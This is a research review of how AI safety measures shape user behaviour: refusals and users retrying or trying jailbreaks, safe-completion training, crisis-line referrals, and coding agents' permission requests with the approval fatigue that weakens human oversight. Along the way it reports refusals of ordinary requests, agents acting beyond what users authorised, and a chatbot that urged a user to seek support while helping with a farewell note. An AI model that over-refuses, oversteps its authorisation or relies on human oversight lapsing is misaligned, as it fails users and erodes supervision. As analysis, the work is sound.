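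Kireyev applied this method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He took the prompts that an automated moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky and measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of each prompt made a large difference for some models. Before the adjustment, users of Koala-13b, a small open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

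Some models appeared in more than one sample, and the method produced 13 estimates precise enough to interpret. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of its refused users would have continued if the model had answered, but only about 17% did.

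The loss shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 13.4 for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024. Users may have grown used to refusals, or OpenAI may have improved them. However, the margins of error overlap (the first ranges from 6.5 to 28.3 points), and each version had a different set of users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts, which suggests the mix of users matters, although those margins overlap too.

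For GPT-3.5, refusals appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, but the margin of error runs from 5.9 points less likely to 22.2 points more likely. Kireyev used a language model to classify what these users wrote next. In 78% of the follow-ups that contained any text, users retried the refused request or escalated to jailbreak tactics, the same proportion as across all 13 groups combined.

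People also often refine a request after getting an answer, which makes that figure less striking. In the combined data, 89% of follow-ups to answers repeated, refined or escalated the request. Jailbreak attempts are a clearer sign of pressure, and they made up 17.3% of follow-ups to GPT-3.5's refusals, compared with 4.6% of follow-ups to its answers. This difference may still partly reflect who was asking, because the classification did not adjust for how risky the original prompts were.

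Kireyev's counts also give a rough estimate of q. The 13 groups include about 22,000 refused conversations, and the user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or 14%. In roughly 2,100 of those messages, the user retried or escalated, so q is about 0.09. With r = 0.8, that would mean 1.08 attempts per intent instead of 1.67.

The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation misses people who started a new conversation. In the three largest WildChat groups, Kireyev matched refused prompts with similar prompts that the model answered. Between 77% and 84% of these pairs came from the same IP address, so resubmitting a request seems to have been common. Some users counted as disengaged may have started again in a new conversation.

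The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers on free research sites, so the effect sizes may not apply to today's products. The method also works poorly for the strictest models, because it relies on chance variation in refusals, which training for more consistent refusals removes. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there were too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

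### Behaviour over weeks

A user who doesn't send another message may have left briefly or permanently. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed individual users of a general-purpose chatbot for weeks after a refusal.

Kireyev cites an earlier study by Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange and 90% followed three or fewer. In those exchanges, the chatbot failed to make progress with a customer's task, which is different from declining a request. The percentages cover only customers who left, so they don't measure how likely a customer is to leave after a failure.

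In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, and companions that used to join in began replying "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the update as a natural experiment to study whether users felt that their companion had become someone else, and how this affected their mental health. Those outcomes don't show how often users kept asking. Subscribers had also lost something they valued and paid for, so their reaction may differ from that of someone whose first request is refused.

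### How the wording of a refusal matters

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether people mind some refusals less than others. They gave 480 participants in the United States a series of requests, each with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine, and asked them to rate the chatbot's replies. The replies ranged from flat refusals to full answers. The replies in between were refusals with an explanation, refusals that suggested a related topic, and *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable details and never mentions that anything is missing.

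Participants preferred full answers, even when imagining a malicious motive. They liked partial compliance next best, and it produced less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Flat refusals reduced participants' stated willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other reply.

These participants were playing a role, saw one prewritten reply to each request and had no opportunity to retry, so what they said about future use may not predict q well. Kireyev's logs contain a little evidence about real behaviour. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The margins of error overlap, though, and the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of request.

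Even if partial compliance annoys people less, it may not reduce attempts. A user who receives a vague answer may be satisfied, or may keep asking for the missing details without realising the model is withholding them. Soft refusals also make r harder to measure. In one group of GPT-4o-mini conversations, a second automated judge classified as answers 82% of the replies that Kireyev had counted as refusals.

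In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Most refusals were explicit and gave ethical reasons, which put the blame on the user. When models softened a refusal, they mostly did so by offering a safer alternative. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether users change their behaviour, lose trust or just rephrase the request, and that abrupt refusals in sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health, may make people feel ashamed. They did not test these ideas on users, but the Stanford team's Alexa experiment, in which asking people why they had been offensive backfired, is consistent with them.

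### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI moved away from simple refusals in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the older training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. Models trained this way could be inconsistent. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered one wording of a question about igniting fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information. This inconsistency gives users a reason to try again after a refusal, since another attempt may get an answer.

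*Safe-completion* training focuses on whether the reply is safe, instead of on what the user seems to intend. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational details, or decline and suggest alternatives. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a useful alternative counts as helpful. Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can.

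Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and by 10 points for malicious ones. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, they also trained two versions of another model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made the model safer on the ambiguous requests and about equally safe on malicious ones. Human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

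GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less severe. On prompts about biological weapons and similar dangers, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Because the prompts were fixed, these results don't show whether safe completions make users retry more or less. In the counting example with r = 0.8, suppose useful alternatives satisfied some people and lowered q from 0.5 to 0.3. The share who eventually got the forbidden material would fall from 33% to 26%, even though the model refused just as often. If general guidance instead encouraged people to press for details and q rose to 0.7, the share would be 45%.

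*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Taking the request elsewhere

Some refused users go to other systems, as people whose community is banned from one social network may regroup on another. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns, which let researchers see how people react when they suddenly lose access to a chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release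 software, but their output then recovered. Programmers with no listed organisation showed no clear change, and neither did broader measures of activity.

After the ban, many Italians seem to have looked for a way back to ChatGPT. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that programmers lost time finding ways round the ban and then went back to work as before, but they could not check this directly because the search and Tor figures cover all Italian internet users.

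*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also reports a sudden jump in attempts to get round Italy's ChatGPT ban, but notes that many employers forbid the tools for doing so on work devices. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate productivity loss of 8.7% and warns that circumvention makes the ban's effect look smaller. If half of the Italian users had regained access, for example, the average loss across all of them would be half the loss among those who stayed cut off.

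The ban is an imperfect model of a refusal. It removed the whole product, so nobody could respond by rewording a request. The studies also detected people returning to ChatGPT, but not people switching to a rival. Switching is easier now than it was in April 2023, because there are more capable chatbots and people can run open models on their own computers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an apparent case of displacement after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. A few weeks later, the user returned to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. It had probably relied on Chinese models running on local computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's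 PM, OpenAI says* (2026). One case can't show how common this is, and OpenAI discovered it only because the user came back for help with editing. Otherwise, the user would have appeared from the logs to have dropped the plan.

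## Training chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help

When a user mentions suicide, developers want a chatbot to withhold dangerous information and escalate to human help, so they train it to suggest a crisis line, a professional or a trusted friend. This training may also change how many people tell the chatbot about a crisis and how many of them then get help.

### How the training works

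OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company trained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of a crisis and what good and bad replies look like, and outside experts reviewed them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and track its replies before and after release. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is partly a matter of judgement.

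In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model gently tells him that no aircraft can do that and suggests calming exercises. It then recommends talking to a professional, a friend or 988, the US crisis line. It ends by asking what frightens him most, so that the conversation can continue after the referral.

OpenAI also switches some conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company started testing this in September 2025 for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch is temporary and applies message by message, and users can ask ChatGPT which model is active.

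Later safeguards extend beyond the current conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Parents can also receive an alert if a child seems to be planning self-harm, although Chakarian reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) that this had not worked. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a contact to receive the alerts.

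### OpenAI's figures and the break-even point

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of crisis were in ChatGPT conversations, and how much lower the updated model's rate of unwanted replies to them was than the August version's. The last column of the table shows how much more common each kind would have to become to cancel the improvement.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in unwanted replies | Break-even rise in prevalence |
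|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 2.9-fold |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 2.9-fold |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 5-fold |

The share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The number of cases would have to grow by a factor of about 2.9 (1/0.35) to cancel a 65% fall in the failure rate, and by a factor of 5 (1/0.2) to cancel an 80% fall. For the 65% fall, messages with signs of suicidal thinking would have to rise from 0.05% to about 0.14% of the total.

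This calculation assumes that the total number of messages stays the same and that the average bad reply does as much damage as before. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimates, and more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If messages grew in proportion to users, prevalence would have to reach 2.3 times its earlier level to cancel the 65% improvement, and 4 times to cancel the 80% improvement.

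We don't know whether prevalence rose, because OpenAI gave figures for only one point in time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company took its sample after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier that year, it had not been searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods improved and as users' behaviour changed. Its February and May 2026 updates describe new safeguards but give no new prevalence figures.

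A second figure would also be hard to compare with the first. OpenAI notes that catching most of these rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. If 0.125% of users are in crisis, it flags 0.15% of all users. If the share in crisis then halves, the share flagged falls by only a third, to 0.10%.

The improvement figures also depend on who is talking to the chatbot, because OpenAI estimated the 65% and 80% falls from real conversations. If the update encouraged people to mention distress earlier, when it is milder and easier to answer well, the failure rate would have dropped even if replies to severe cases had not improved.

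A fixed test avoids that problem but exaggerates how much room there is for prevalence to rise. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), acceptable replies in a set of difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, so failures fell by 90%. Judging by that test, prevalence could rise almost tenfold before the benefit disappeared, compared with 2.9-fold in real conversations. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a large gain was to be expected.

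### Three ways referrals could change prevalence

After the training, people may confide in the chatbot more, or they may hide their distress or talk about it elsewhere. They may also follow its referrals and get help, so that fewer of them have another crisis.

| Hypothesis | What the chatbot's logs would contain | What would happen in the world |
|---|---|---|
| People confide more | More users mentioning a crisis, often earlier and with milder signs | About as many crises, but fewer that nobody hears about |
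| People hide their distress or leave | Fewer explicit mentions, more vague wording and some missing users | As many crises, or more |
| People get help | Fewer users who mention a crisis again weeks later | Fewer repeated crises and more contact with services |

The number of crisis messages falls both when people hide their crises and when they get help, so a drop could reflect either failure or success. All three effects could also happen at once in different people, and the total might barely change.

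### Do people confide more?

People already have reasons to tell a chatbot things they keep from others. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About a third said they had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. One participant had been having problems with her boyfriend, who was her only source of support.

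If fear of judgement keeps people silent, training a chatbot to respond more kindly could plausibly lead more of them to speak up. The survey cannot test this, because it ran in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 and the October update, and had no comparison group. It also relied on people's own accounts of the instance they remembered best.

This effect probably has a limit. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI already turn to it for help. If the same were true of ChatGPT users with suicidal thoughts, the number confiding in it could only slightly more than double, which would not reach the 2.9-fold break-even unless each person also sent more messages. But admitting to suicidal thoughts is harder than asking for advice on coping, so the share who already confide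 in ChatGPT may be much lower, leaving more room for growth.

### Do people hide their distress or leave?

Ni and Yang (2025) hypothesize in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that when a chatbot abruptly ends an emotional conversation, a vulnerable person can feel rejected and so become less willing to seek help later, but they have no data on this.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. They also counted replies that steer the user towards a different topic as refusals. One user mentioned that alcohol now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. Another switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused.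 A third was wary of the 988 crisis line because a call can lead to a police visit.

These accounts from six volunteers show that displacement happens, but they cannot show how often. The evidence that people hide their distress is even weaker. One user had learned to recognise the stock phrases that meant something she had said was "tripping the system", and anyone who knows this could start to avoid the trigger. A psychologist described clients who say they will tell her nothing more after she had to report their suicidal plans, but those clients were reacting to a human therapist and the police.

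Some people disguise their messages for reasons unrelated to training. One person in Ajmani and colleagues' survey wanted to know about her own condition, but asked a chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. A detector that looked for explicit first-person statements would miss her question. If training made such indirect questions more common, the prevalence it measured in the logs would fall.

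Many more people reacted to ChatGPT's model switching in September 2025. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes numerous complaints on Reddit, especially from paying users, that they could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened. However, the complaints were mostly about losing a chosen model, and nobody counted how many of these users had been in distress, how many left, or how many changed what they wrote.

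Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users also found GPT-5 colder than the model it replaced and felt they had lost a friend. If these users left, OpenAI would count fewer emotionally reliant users, even if none of them had become less reliant on chatbots.

Users' reactions can also change the next model. In mid-October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users can now choose its personality. The same month, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. He also cited strong competition, so the complaints were probably not the only reason. Even so, the episode suggests a commercial feedback loop in which safety training displeases some users and the company adjusts the model to win them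 back.

### Do referrals lead to help?

In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 60% of people took a constructive step after talking to the chatbot. Of all respondents, 22% used a coping technique it suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated suggestion and went to sleep.

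Both results are weaker than they look. The people who sought care might have done so anyway. Most respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, so people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond to the survey. If 5% of such people called a helpline, a sample of 53 would still contain no callers about 7% of the time. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, and others may not have needed a helpline.

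Among younger people, chatbots seem to supplement other help more than they replace it. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also got help elsewhere, though about two-thirds wanted more. The survey does not show whether a chatbot had referred them to that other help.

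Tang and colleagues found some evidence that people come to accept a referral later. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was easy to follow. Survey participants who rated examples of refusals also expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones, with averages of 4.07 and 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The long-term average is close to neutral, and the ratings were opinions about examples, not measured effects.

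Many people decline a referral at first. Nepal, Heo and colleagues note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call it. To test how chatbots respond when users decline, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, the scripted user began by stating suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times.

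All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user said no. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In all five available comparisons between consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

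It is unclear whether chatbots that keep referring users to human help serve them better. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but seldom asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed, whereas the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which might encourage people to keep confiding in the chatbot and put off telling anyone else. Because the user was scripted, the experiment could not measure whether referrals lead people to call a helpline, annoy them or affect whether they come back the next week.

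The chatbots rarely tried to find out why a user had declined outside help; of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek it, only 2% asked what stood in the way. Ajmani and colleagues recommend preparing people for human contact gradually, for example by helping them choose someone to call and practise what to say. Whether this would lead more people to seek help is also untested.

In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions and found that recent ones did more to connect people with human support than GPT-4o and others of its generation. The two results are compatible because Transluce compared models released up to two years apart, while Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions and looked specifically at what happened after a user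 said no.

### California's law and what a count of referrals measures

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Nepal and colleagues say that since January 2026 these chatbots have had to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues say that operators must also report on their use of this procedure. They worry that such rules favour standard replies that protect the company over replies that suit the user.

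An obvious figure to report is the number of referrals. If each person who tells a chatbot about a crisis receives one referral, this equals the number of people in crisis multiplied by the share who tell the chatbot. The figures in this table are invented.

| What happens | People in crisis | Share who tell the chatbot | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| More people confide | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
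| Some people hide their distress | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Some people get lasting help | 750 | 40% | 300 |
| More people confide and some get lasting help | 750 | 60% | 450 |

A regulator who saw referrals fall from 400 to 300 could not tell whether there were fewer crises or whether fewer people were talking about them. In the last row, referrals rise by an eighth even though crises fall by a quarter.

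The count also depends on how persistently the chatbot refers people. In Nepal and colleagues' script, Gemini 3.7 Flash would typically make about 11 referrals before the user changed the subject, and Claude Opus 5.5 would make about one, for the same user with the same problem. Persistence fell by about half between versions of the two OpenAI chatbots they compared. If a company counted every message that contained a referral, an update like that could sharply reduce its total even if its users hadn't changed.

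A reply that refers someone to help can still be unsafe. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports Transluce's finding that a model may urge someone to seek support and, in the same response, help with a farewell note. That reply would count as a success if evaluators counted only referrals.

Counting people instead of messages would remove the effect of one person sending many messages, but only information from outside the chatbot, such as surveys or health records, could show whether a user who stops writing has recovered.

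## Training agents to ask permission, and how users respond

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to complete a programming task. Some commands can destroy work or expose a password, so many agents ask the user to approve them first. Unlike a crisis chatbot, which escalates by referring the user to outside help, a coding agent escalates to its own user. Approval only helps if the user reads the request, and people read less carefully when they get many.

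Requests to the user come from two sources. The software around the model pauses for approval before certain kinds of action, regardless of the model's training. Developers also train models to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous. Most of the evidence concerns the software's requests, but the model's questions also take up the user's attention.

### How extra requests can reduce protection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Most of these requests are harmless, so a user who approves without reading almost never regrets it. Users who tire of the requests can run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or switch the requests off. Switching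 them off is easier, because a sandbox takes work to set up and maintain.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, notes that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. The survey also warns that "always allow" rules widen what an agent can do unchecked without users noticing.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but even a careful user couldn't tell what the script does without opening it.

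Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of fatigue. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, called the capacity, and then becomes less reliable:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity), with a minimum of 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the chance falls from 100% at the 25th request to 20% at the 65th and stays there. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and the software can roughly rank them by risk. The table compares three policies, assuming the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day's requests.

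| Actions the user must approve | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 riskiest | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| The 40 riskiest | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| All 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |

When the agent asks about all 200 actions, the user catches half as many dangerous ones as when it asks about only 40. The 160 extra requests cover only two more dangerous actions, and they make the user much worse at catching the other eight. They also cut the share of requests that involve a dangerous action from 20% to 5%, which gives the user less reason to read them. If a quarter of users switched the requests off in response, the average number caught would fall further, to 2.8.

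A test that only checked whether the agent asks before a dangerous action would rank these policies in the wrong order, giving ten out of ten to the agent that asks about everything and eight to the one that asks about 40 actions. In the formula for expected harm, the conditional failure rate now depends partly on how often the system asks for permission.

Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything let 57% of dangerous actions through, while the best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan has not fitted to real people.

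### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

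The decline is consistent with Turan's model, but Turan's reviewer catches everything at first, while about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If the early rate had lasted throughout, about 17% of testers would have caught the command instead of 13.6%, so fatigue within a session explains few of the misses. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, or they may not have understood the command. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random. If fast, careless testers were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline reflects differences between testers.

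The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this probably made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work.

Anthropic was also justifying its decision to start new sessions on several of its plans in *auto mode* from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Its earlier post was more cautious, reporting that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. Anthropic also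 acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

A smaller study without a product to promote also found that people approve actions they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. According to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Permission rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than case-by-case approval or automated review.

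### What users approve in practice

In Anthropic's usage data, which come from people doing their own work, users approve 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most users (62%) have at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But this is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command, because people may reject a plan simply to get an approach they prefer, and a plan is easier to judge than a line of code.

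Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. How closely they checked an action depended on its risk and scope, how well it fitted the task, how much they trusted the agent and how pressed they were for time. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. A permission system that learned from past decisions could treat habitual clicks as consent and ask less often. It would then collect less evidence of what users would have refused.

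### Fading vigilance or better supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

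Anthropic interprets the findings as showing that experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets them as a change in the form of oversight, although it reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. If Anthropic is right, experienced users are saving their attention for the moments that need it, much as the policy of asking about 40 actions does in the worked example.

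The less reassuring interpretation is that users relax because nothing bad has happened to them yet. If an agent causes serious damage in one session out of 1,000, almost half of users would get through 750 sessions without seeing any (0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47). They would have good reason to trust the agent with ordinary work, but they would have learned little about the risk of rare disasters.

The reasons people interrupt support this second interpretation, at least for dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These interruptions direct the work, but few seem intended to prevent damage. A user who is watching may also react too late, since a command can delete files before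 they can stop it.

The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. New users can then correct the agent by rejecting a request, so they have less need to interrupt it.

The mix of users probably changed as well. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. People who used Claude Code only occasionally or gave up on it never reached that many, so some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect heavy users who were more permissive from the start.

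Researchers could test this directly by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in automatically approved sessions and counting how many experienced users stop it in time. Neither of Anthropic's studies did this. The February study only observed ordinary use, and the testers in the August study responded to permission requests.

Claude's questions are also part of the supervision. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification, and Claude does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to seek approval or confirmation only 11% of the time. Users might pay more attention to a real choice than to another request to run a command, which would fit with how often they reject plans. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at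 the wrong moments.

### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Studies of partly automated cars have filmed the same drivers over time. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 drivers a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used a system like Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. If Autopilot detects no force on the steering wheel, it displays a reminder. If the driver ignores it, the warnings get louder, and eventually the car slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

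| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that went no further | 262 | 331 | Up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% |

Many drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid a serious warning. Around ordinary reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. A carmaker that counted only serious warnings would wrongly conclude that drivers had become much more attentive.

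The percentages are less precise than they look, because only 72 reminders escalated and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The safeguard did get drivers to respond faster, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that more robust versions could encourage safer driving. In about half of the ordinary reminders where the cameras could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Like permission requests for harmless commands, these reminders interrupted people who were doing nothing wrong.

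*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study in which MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, followed 29 drivers for a month as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist. In two of three groups, drivers were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

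Inattention is easier to detect in a car than in a coding session. A distracted driver triggers more reminders to pay attention, so the number of reminders is some evidence of distraction. A coding agent's permission requests depend on what the agent does, so an inattentive user gets no more of them than a careful one, and both usually click "approve".

### Risk compensation and its critics

People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, an effect called *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. He concluded that the rules protected people inside cars but led drivers to take more risks, which killed more pedestrians and other people outside.

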